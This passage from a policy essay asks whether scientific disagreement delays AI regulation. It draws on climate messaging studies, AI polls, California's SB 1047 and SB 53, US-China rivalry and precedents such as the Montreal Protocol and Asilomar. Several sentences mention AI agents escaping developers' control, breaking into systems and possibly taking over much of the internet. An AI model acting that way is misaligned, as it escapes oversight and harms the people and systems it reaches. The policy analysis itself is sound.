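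The effect shrank at each later step. The team found that each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.07 points more worry on a 100-point scale, and each point of worry went with 0.19 points more support for public action. Multiplying the two gives 0.013 points of support through worry for each point of perceived agreement. Adding the paths through belief in climate change and its human causes brings the total to about 0.04. The whole message therefore raised support by roughly half a point out of 100.

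Even that half-point is uncertain. The team randomly assigned the message, so the message clearly changed people's estimates of scientific agreement. But they didn't randomly assign worry, so people who became both more worried and more supportive during the survey may have done so for some other reason.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) was much larger, with 10,527 participants recruited online. Some of them saw similar messages. The messages raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. That would put the average reader above about 68% of the control group. The effects on beliefs about climate change were between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, equivalent to moving the average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The messages did not directly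 increase support for public action.

These experiments raised perceived agreement, but sceptics might lower it. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes earlier studies in which people perceived less agreement after reading material from sceptical organisations, or news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space. In a later experiment, reported by Dolan (2025) in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, brief exposure to misinformation lowered perceived agreement and tended to reduce support for public action.

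If the 2015 climate figures applied to AI, each percentage point by which a voter underestimated expert agreement would lower her support for action by 0.04 points out of 100. A voter who believes that only half of AI researchers want more safety research, when 72% of those surveyed do, is wrong by 22 points, so her support would fall by about 0.9 points. That is tiny compared with the large majorities who tell pollsters they want AI regulated. But a sustained campaign might have a larger effect than a single message, and nobody has shown that the climate figures apply to AI.

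### When agreement looks suspicious

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing disagreement itself. The experiment involved 2,545 Americans, including a control group of 847 who received no other information about climate science. The researchers asked people to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change, and to say how strongly they would believe this in each case.

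In the control group, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement. Moving from an even split to 99% agreement would raise belief by about 12 points on average. But about a quarter of the group believed less, overall, as agreement rose. Going from 97% to 99% agreement reduced belief for 54% of them.

Orchinik and colleagues attribute this to what people infer about the scientists. Near-unanimity might mean that the scientists are skilled and have all found the truth, or that they are biased and protecting one another. People who took it as a sign of skill were more likely to become convinced. When the team gave another group a paragraph on the long history of climate science, belief rose by a further 2.4 points, even though the paragraph did not discuss how likely human-caused climate change was.

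Advocates of AI safety may therefore hurt their own cause by overstating expert agreement. A claim that nearly every AI researcher fears extinction would be false, and it might also sound like collusion. Readers who know that many of the experts work for AI companies could easily suspect their motives.

The experiment is a limited guide to policy because the levels of agreement were hypothetical, all the participants were American, and the team measured belief in climate change but didn't ask about support for any law.

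### What people do when they hear about AI

In *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), researchers at three American universities applied the gateway belief model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Telling people that scientists agreed made them more supportive of AI research and more willing to raise awareness of it. The effects were indirect, as the messages raised perceived agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope.

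These experiments concern AI's potential benefits, so they cannot show whether agreement about its dangers would increase support for safety rules. Someone who becomes more hopeful about AI might want more money for medical research and also see less need to test new models. The experiments suggest, though, that perceived agreement matters for AI as well as for climate change.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to be told either that AI experts are divided or that they agree, and then compared the two groups' support for regulation. The claim that expert disagreement reduces public support for AI policy therefore rests mainly on the analogy with climate change.

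Hearing counterarguments may make people less worried about AI, judging by an informal poll. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace describes showing about 570 Americans arguments that AI might threaten humanity, in four rounds. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 people whose answers she reports from that round, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

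A split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur by chance about once in 80 polls, so the counterarguments probably had some effect. But Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy", and she did not randomly assign people to the rounds. People saw objections to an argument, which is different from seeing that experts disagree.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' estimates. The argument was that experts gave substantial credence, for example 5%, to human extinction. Participants' average estimate started at 24%, so a commenter suggested that many of them moved down towards the experts' figure. Honestly reporting expert opinion can reassure people who were more frightened than the experts.

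People can become more worried about AI after hearing both sides. At the Harvard event on AI risk, the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The event had no control group and a self-selected audience, so the result is little evidence of how the public would react to a disagreement on television.

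### A real incident against a warning

Public support also has to be strong enough for politicians to notice. A voter who agrees that AI needs rules but never considers the issue when voting puts little pressure on Congress. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that people in five countries ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change and unemployment. They argue that when the public cares little about an issue, politicians and interest groups largely decide the outcome.

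In October 2025 the team tested which messages might change this. They asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages on six themes, including jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Concrete warnings about jobs and children also did better than appeals to consensus.

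This method can rank messages, but it can't show whether any of them works. If a warning about extinction persuaded 20% of readers to write to their representative and one about jobs persuaded 30%, the first would still lose almost every comparison. The study measured what people said would motivate them rather than what they did. It also used only three messages per theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

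The study came from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Its authors want to mobilise public support for policies to reduce AI risk and regard existential risk as real, so they had no clear reason to want it to come last. But they overstate the result in places. They write that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while their own account puts it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

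A University of Zurich team reached a compatible result in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News, people became more afraid of catastrophe after reading headlines about it, but they still worried much more about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

The Hugging Face breach gave campaigners a concrete example of a danger that had seemed abstract. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held separately with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a message to show how they feel about each part.

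In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the breach. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The research firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The comparison is weak evidence because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and adding an acknowledgment that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Its summary doesn't name a sponsor or give the group sizes or any scores. Focus groups also can't show how many Americans would react the same way.

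Participants in the July groups supported all six policies they heard about, including testing by the Department of Energy and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If voters in general are like them, legislators do not need to settle the dispute over extinction before passing such rules.

### The veto of SB 1047

California nearly enacted a strict AI safety law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to the largest models, chiefly those costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test powerful models before release and be able to shut them down completely. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the bill would also have made companies liable for harms their models caused. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins.

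Prominent researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Yann LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI research group, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on computer vision. Only some of their objections were about how dangerous AI is. Li wrote in Fortune that the bill was well meant but would harm academic research and developers who share their models openly. Ng argued that legislators should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. LeCun made similar points but also dismissed the fear of an AI takeover.

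Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The reasons he gave were mostly about the remedy:

- The bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.
- By doing so it could give the public "a false sense of security", in words quoted by The Hill.
- It could hold back innovation that benefits the public.
- It could burden California's leading AI companies while they competed in a global race.

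These reasons are all consistent with AI being dangerous. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes Newsom as saying that the bill was not the best way to protect the public from "real threats posed by the technology". Elsewhere in his message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he also asked for rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do, so scientific uncertainty may have helped to delay the law.

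Some of Newsom's objections also conflict with each other. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to cover them too, but a broader law would burden the small companies and university laboratories that opponents such as Li wanted to protect. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi argues that the bill demanded less than the governor implied, since it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

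We can't tell from the veto message how much the researchers influenced Newsom, who had his own reasons to worry about the industry. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), a statement by the bill's sponsors, noted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, as listed by Forbes, were based in California. Meta, Google and OpenAI had all opposed the bill. If Newsom wanted to please them, it would have helped him that respected scientists were making some of the same arguments.

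### Why the next bill passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the earlier bill's requirement to build in the ability to shut a model down completely, and its broad liability for harm.

Researchers showed little sign of moving closer together before the law passed, which suggests that the dispute over the danger was not the main obstacle. Their support for safety research barely changed between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and their estimates of the danger remained far apart. The bill changed far more. SB 53 asked for less than SB 1047 and focused on disclosure, which many opponents of the earlier bill could accept. Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed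 SB 53.

Experts did move closer to agreement on the remedy. After the veto, Newsom asked Li, one of the best-known critics of the first bill, and two other scholars to lead a group that would advise him. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended greater transparency, outside checks and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on the group's work when he revised the second bill, SB 53.

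Disagreement probably delayed California's law by up to a year and kept the stricter provisions out of it. If Li was right about their effect on research, California got a better law by waiting, but if the liability rules would have made companies more careful, the state still lacks some protection it would have had.

Another California bill, SB 813, shows how much a bill's design can change the politics. As introduced in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems as safe. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified companies would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. A company that thinks catastrophe is absurd might still seek certification for the legal protection. But a lenient certifier could shield a careless company.

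### Doubt or rivalry?

Federal politicians gave a wider range of reasons in 2026. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that casting doubt on AI development would benefit China. The table compares his position with those of other leaders, using Newsom's veto message and statements collected by TimesLIVE.

| Who | View of the danger | Argument about policy | Position on new rules |
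|---|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom, 2024 | The threats are real | The bill targets the wrong models and may slow innovation | Vetoed SB 1047 |
| Donald Trump | No guardrail needed beyond a strong president | Doubt about AI helps China | Opposed |
| Jensen Huang | No chance that the world ends in 2030 | Existing liability laws are enough | Opposed |
| Mark Warner, Democratic senator | Much of the doomsday talk is wrong | Congress should set safety standards | Wanted a law by the end of 2026 |

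Warner and Huang both dismiss talk of doomsday but draw opposite conclusions about legislation. Newsom accepted that the danger was real and still vetoed the bill. A politician's view of the danger is therefore a poor predictor of how they will act on a particular law.

Unlike scientific doubt, Trump's argument about China need not weaken as evidence of danger grows. Suppose an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% if both countries race and 6% if only China does. If the United States stops, it reduces the risk by two percentage points but gives China the lead. If she thinks losing the lead would be a twentieth as bad as a catastrophe, it is equivalent to a 5% risk of one, so she will choose to race. If new evidence more than doubles her estimates, to 18% and 16%, she will make the same choice, because stopping would still reduce the risk by only two points.

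She would change her mind if she thought that American restraint removed more of the risk, or that China would also stop. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups reasoned similarly, worrying that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

The US and Chinese governments agreed in 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but each has reasons to distrust the other. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, wrote that Amodei's call to slow down was really meant to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten his country's critical infrastructure. That fear may not make China want to slow down, since it is also a reason to build better defences and perhaps better models. Talks can help even if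 the two governments never agree about the risk of extinction, for example by giving them a way to warn each other about an escaped AI agent. But neither government could trust the other to slow down without reliable inspections.

At home, the administration backed a voluntary White House accord with AI companies. The accord shows that a government opposed to new regulation can still support some safety measures. But it can't solve the companies' coordination problem, because a company that fears losing to a rival can stop complying without breaking the law.

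Doubt and rivalry do not affect every government equally. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, supported calls for a pause and planned to invite the main developers to discuss the risks. She had access to the same divided experts as Trump. But no European company leads the AI race, so Europe would lose less from a pause, and her support for one does not show what she would do if a European company were ahead.

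### Officials who see the danger

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* offers some evidence about what officials think privately. It surveyed 111 national security professionals, including current and former officials, military officers and other experts, between April and July 2026. Forty percent gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050.

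In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology also reports asking respondents what level of risk they would accept and still push to maintain American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above that level.

So an official can see a serious risk and still favour the race. Someone who expects a 5% risk and would accept 10% should want to continue, while someone who expects 2% and would accept only 1% should want to stop. Two officials could also agree on the risk but disagree about the policy because they value American leadership differently. But the 61% suggests that most of these respondents thought the race was already at or past the limit of the risk they would accept. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that national security experts as a group knowingly prefer the race to safety.

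The institute says strong private support for mandatory regulation has not led to broad public calls for it. Officials may fear for their careers or doubt speaking out would achieve anything. A minister or legislator who hears only the public debate could greatly underestimate how worried the security establishment is.

Supporters of "mandatory" regulation also disagree about what form it should take. Among the 42 respondents who answered the questions on cybersecurity, 93% favoured some regulatory standard, but 36% wanted a mixture of federal and industry-specific rules, 31% wanted industry-specific standards, and only 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all industries. A bill proposing any one of these options could fail even though nearly all of the respondents favoured regulation.

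The respondents were not a random sample of officials. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey, although the Forecasting Research Institute was also a partner. The survey's lead author noted that it closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of their models, so the answers may understate how worried the respondents later became.

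### Doubt as a political tool

Some opponents of regulation may encourage doubt because it is useful to them. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered this possibility in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). His main comparison is with the tobacco industry, which spent decades questioning the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A company using this strategy can get legislators to put off a decision by making the question look unsettled, even if it never wins the scientific argument.

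Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest intellectual debate, but he warned that AI companies might later have enough money at stake to copy the tobacco industry. The climate experiments suggest that the first part of this strategy could work, since sceptical material can lower perceived agreement. They give less reason to expect a large effect on voters. A campaign could still influence politicians directly, by providing witnesses for a friendly committee or giving a governor a respectable reason for a veto.

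By 2026 the industry had the money that Baum foresaw and was spending some of it on political campaigns against regulation. But whereas tobacco companies publicly denied a danger that their own scientists had recognised, the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly warning of one. The best-known arguments against new rules, from Newsom's veto to Trump's remarks about China, have also relied more on innovation and rivalry than on denying that AI can do harm. Companies can use those arguments to delay regulation without manufacturing scientific doubt.

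Disagreement can also easily be mistaken for manufactured doubt. When Li opposed SB 1047, she had recently founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was campaigning against the bill. That connection is a good reason to check her arguments carefully, but it does not show that she was insincere. University researchers without such investment shared her concern about openly released models.

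Every side can accuse the others of bad faith. The Global Times treated Amodei's warning as a cover for American dominance, just as some safety advocates treat scepticism as a cover for profit. If a motive were enough to dismiss an argument, Amodei's arguments and those of his critics in the industry would all have to be dismissed. Better evidence of manufactured doubt would be internal documents that contradict a company's public claims, hidden payments to supposedly independent experts, or researchers who keep repeating a claim that their own results have refuted. Without such evidence, legislators have to answer the objection itself. California did so after the veto, when its governor asked one of the bill's critics to help work out what a better law would require.

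## Have other fields acted without scientific agreement?

California passed its second AI bill while researchers' estimates of the danger remained far apart, so at least one government has acted without scientific agreement. Older cases from other fields allow a broader test of whether agreement is necessary for action and whether it is sufficient. One clear case of costly precautions taken while experts still disagreed would refute the first claim, and one of inaction after they agreed would refute the second. But a few famous cases can't show how often disagreement delays action, since historians seldom write about precautions that nobody took.

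### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were drifting up into the stratosphere, where radiation would break them down and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from harmful ultraviolet light. Since the reactions do not use up the chlorine, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

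Within a few years, several large American companies removed CFCs from their spray cans, and in 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency did not have to prove that harm would occur.

The scientific case for going further then weakened. In reports from 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at 2–4%, down from an earlier estimate of 10–15%, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). The first international ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

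In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Governments began formal negotiations in December 1986, and in September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000.

Much of the science was still in dispute when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, lists the gaps in the evidence in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. At existing emission levels, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. The available measurements showed that ultraviolet light at ground level had decreased. Most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly,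 and it might have had a natural cause.

Better evidence came soon after the signing. About two weeks later, scientists on an Antarctic expedition announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen between 1969 and 1986, and blamed CFCs and related chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, announced the same month that it would phase out CFCs, according to a case study by the business school INSEAD (2026). Governments later extended the treaty from eight chemicals to more than 90. The treaty has ended 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

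Governments can act on a danger before scientists agree about it. Benedick had some reason to make the ozone treaty he helped negotiate look bold, but Maxwell and Briscoe also describe a fierce debate at the time over what had caused the ozone hole.

However, the scientists did agree about a good deal. About 150 of them, from several countries, had worked for more than a year on a joint assessment of the stratosphere. Benedick calls an accepted body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". The negotiators worked from the same evidence, even though nobody could say how much ozone the world would lose. The case is therefore weaker evidence that governments can act when experts also disagree about the basic facts.

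### What DuPont stood to gain

Industry's interests help explain why governments acted in 1987 and not earlier. CFCs had become a poor business for DuPont. The American ban on most CFC spray cans had left producers with too many factories, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban.

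DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive. The company expected the substitutes it later developed to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs were available, but a treaty limiting CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont was well placed to supply it. Customers could also afford them, since if a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a substitute at eight times the price would add $14 to the refrigerator's price, or less than 3%.

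In June 1986 DuPont's scientists began reviewing the evidence, and they concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Its managers also expected strict American rules, which would have hurt DuPont more than its foreign rivals. That September, three months before the negotiations opened, the company announced its support for international limits. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. Benedick writes that the American team once found an official European negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

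European and American companies could read the same scientific papers, so the science alone can't explain why they took different sides. But it did matter, and it seems to have influenced DuPont largely by changing the laws the company expected. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the predicted ozone loss fell and regulation looked less likely, and changed its position after the ozone hole appeared.

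The treaty's design also helped. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a country could not easily profit by letting others make the cuts. Governments could tighten the limits as evidence came in, so they did not have to settle the science before signing.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists went further than the ozone negotiators by stopping some of their own research. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to use recombinant DNA techniques, which join genes from different organisms, to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg shelved the plan.

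The technique soon became much easier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a letter that Berg and other leading biologists published in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to halt two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria a kind of drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. Many scientists thought the request was unjustified, but Berg says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone followed it.

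In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. The 155 participants included 21 from the news media, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The scientists disagreed about how large the risks were and what to do about them, but in a show of hands an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions.

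Three prominent scientists, Joshua Lederberg, Stanley Cohen and James Watson, voted against the organisers' document, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). Watson had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) names only Watson and Lederberg as speaking against the document. They warned that regulating risks nobody could measure in advance might bring the police into the laboratory.

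The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on eating or smoking at work to air locks and showers on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to put off a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

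The show of hands may have overstated the agreement. Grace reports that the organisers had hoped to avoid a vote and declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. Later accounts by Cohen and Herbert Boyer, another pioneer of the technique, suggest that the atmosphere made people afraid to vote as they believed. If so, the conference is a worse model of open debate but stronger evidence that a field can adopt burdensome rules without real agreement about the danger.

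### Why the biologists obeyed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations in June 1976. Scientists had to follow them to receive NIH grants. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, notes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that basic research depended on public money. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could therefore lose much of its income. Companies did not have to follow them, but Grace found that they apparently always did.

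No funder enforced the 1974 moratorium, so fear of losing a grant doesn't explain why scientists observed it. Reputation probably mattered more. The scientists who signed the letter were among the most eminent in a small field, and they would have seen the published results of anyone who defied them. The halt also lasted only about seven months, and many scientists feared that legislators would restrain them if they did not restrain themselves.

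Fredrickson describes about five years of angry public dispute after the scientists' agreement at Asilomar, in which legislators drafted bills and opponents asked courts to forbid the research. Congress never passed special restrictions, but the scientists had to defend their rules to people who had not attended.

Those who doubted the danger turned out to be right. Berg writes that scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. The precautions slowed some research, but scientists with little experience of microbes learned safer habits from them, and the NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence became more reassuring. Asilomar, which people cite as a precedent for AI, was a false alarm that the participants handled with fairly little disruption to research.

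### Climate change and tobacco

Climate change shows that scientific agreement does not guarantee effective action. In 1992 governments adopted a convention to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, said it was unequivocal that humans had warmed the climate. Yet the world emitted far more carbon dioxide in the early 2020s than in 1992.

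Cutting emissions is much harder than replacing CFCs. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and almost everyone uses them. Each country also pays for its own cuts while other countries receive most of the benefit. If a country with 1% of the world's population spends $10 billion to prevent $50 billion of damage spread evenly among the world's people, its own share of the benefit is only $0.5 billion. Its leaders can find that policy hard to defend at home even if they accept everything climate scientists tell them.

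Campaigns to cast doubt on climate science may have made the delay worse. But in experiments, telling people that scientists agree barely changed their support for action, which suggests that such doubt was not the main obstacle. Scientific agreement may still have helped. Some countries have cut their emissions, and the world total might have grown faster if scientists had remained divided.

The tobacco industry delayed action on smoking by casting doubt on the evidence, even after scientists largely agreed. By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies responded in 1954 with newspaper advertisements that called the evidence inconclusive and promised more research. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 internal memo, "Doubt is our product." By then the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes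 lung cancer, but Congress had required only a mild warning on cigarette packets. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

Smokers' addiction, governments' tobacco tax revenue, and some states' dependence on the crop also contributed to the delay, but the companies evidently thought doubt was worth paying for. Public beliefs about scientific agreement can therefore matter politically even when they are wrong.

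### An experiment in avoiding catastrophe

People who agree that a danger exists may also fail to act because nobody knows where it begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in a laboratory with 400 students at a German university, who played in groups of ten for real money.

Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Each had €11 to spend on chips, plus €20 that they could not spend on them. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

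If everyone buys 15 chips, each player spends €6, receives €7.50 from the group's chips, and finishes with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each finishes with €16. A player who buys nothing while the other nine buy 15 each saves €6 but gives up €0.75 in payments and loses €15 because the group misses the target. Cheating loses money because a single cheat is enough to bring on the catastrophe. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement.

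In a second version, the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Cheating was still a bad idea, because it saved €6 and cost at least €10.75.

In a third version, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, a player who buys a €1 chip gets back only €0.20, although the group as a whole gets €2. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again, because each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though everyone would finish with €30 if they all bought 20 chips.

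The table shows the results for ten groups in each version. In the fourth, both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The two failures with a known threshold each happened because one player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Nearly everyone else in those versions bought what they had pledged. In the third version, the average group pledged 158 chips and bought 77. These players all had the same information and knew that a catastrophe was possible, so disagreement can't explain why they failed.

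Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later found that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails when it is wide. With the payoffs above, the dividing line is a range of about 15 chips, because each expensive chip then cuts the chance of losing €15 by about 1/15, which is worth the €1 it costs. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

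The finding about the size of the loss offers limited reassurance about AI, because uncertainty about severity is harmless only while everyone expects a loss large enough to be worth avoiding. Every player knew that crossing the threshold would cost at least €10. A player who expected to lose only €5 would gain €0.25 by buying nothing, saving €6 and giving up €5.75. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% may be in that position, like the less worried firm in the earlier two-company example.

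The experiment also left out much of what real governments can do. The students bought their chips once, for small sums, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. The ozone negotiators faced an unknown threshold too. Benedick reports that chlorine over Antarctica tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed when chlorine passed two parts per billion. The Montreal Protocol succeeded anyway, because countries that refused to join faced trade restrictions as well as a distant risk to the ozone layer. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of treaty for dangers whose threshold nobody can find.

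### How AI compares

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few large producers | A small research community | Almost everyone | A few frontier developers, mostly in two countries |
| Cost of restraint | Modest, once companies had substitutes | A short delay and some equipment | High | Potentially the lead over a rival company or country |
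| Checking compliance | Fairly easy, as producers already reported their output | Easy in laboratories with public grants | Fairly easy to estimate from fuel use | Hard without access to the companies |
| Visible early damage | The Antarctic hole | None | Growing | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe |

AI resembles the ozone case in that there are few producers and an alarming event came as a surprise. Like the ozone hole, the Hugging Face breach was real damage whose meaning experts disputed. But DuPont could sell its customers a substitute chemical, while a company that stops training more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell. A law that required safer models might create a market for them, giving the companies best at making them a reason to support it. This incentive would help with testing and containment more than with a general slowdown. The ozone layer also deteriorated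 over decades, which gave governments time to strengthen a weak treaty, whereas Amodei fears that AI agents could take over much of the internet within months.

The biologists' moratorium is the closest precedent for the AI companies' pauses in 2026, because in both cases people doing the research raised the alarm. The two may also share a weakness, since Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another Asilomar organiser, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. The comparison fails mainly because of money. The NIH could withhold grants from a careless biologist, but no public funder has that power over OpenAI or Anthropic. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work where economic interests are strong.

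AI resembles climate change in that restraint requires large sacrifices, countries compete with each other, and the threshold for danger is unknown. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people could lose control of it, and experts disagree about whether such a point exists. Judging by the experiment, a pact that relied only on fear of reaching that point would probably fail. But an AI agreement would need far fewer parties than a climate treaty, which should make it easier to negotiate and enforce.

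Governments could also copy the Montreal Protocol and restrict trade with countries that refuse to join, for example by denying them advanced chips. This would work only if the countries that make the chips and chipmaking equipment took part, and if excluded countries could not make their own. Any serious agreement would have to include China, which has strong reasons to try to make its own chips.

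## Can people who disagree about the danger support the same work?

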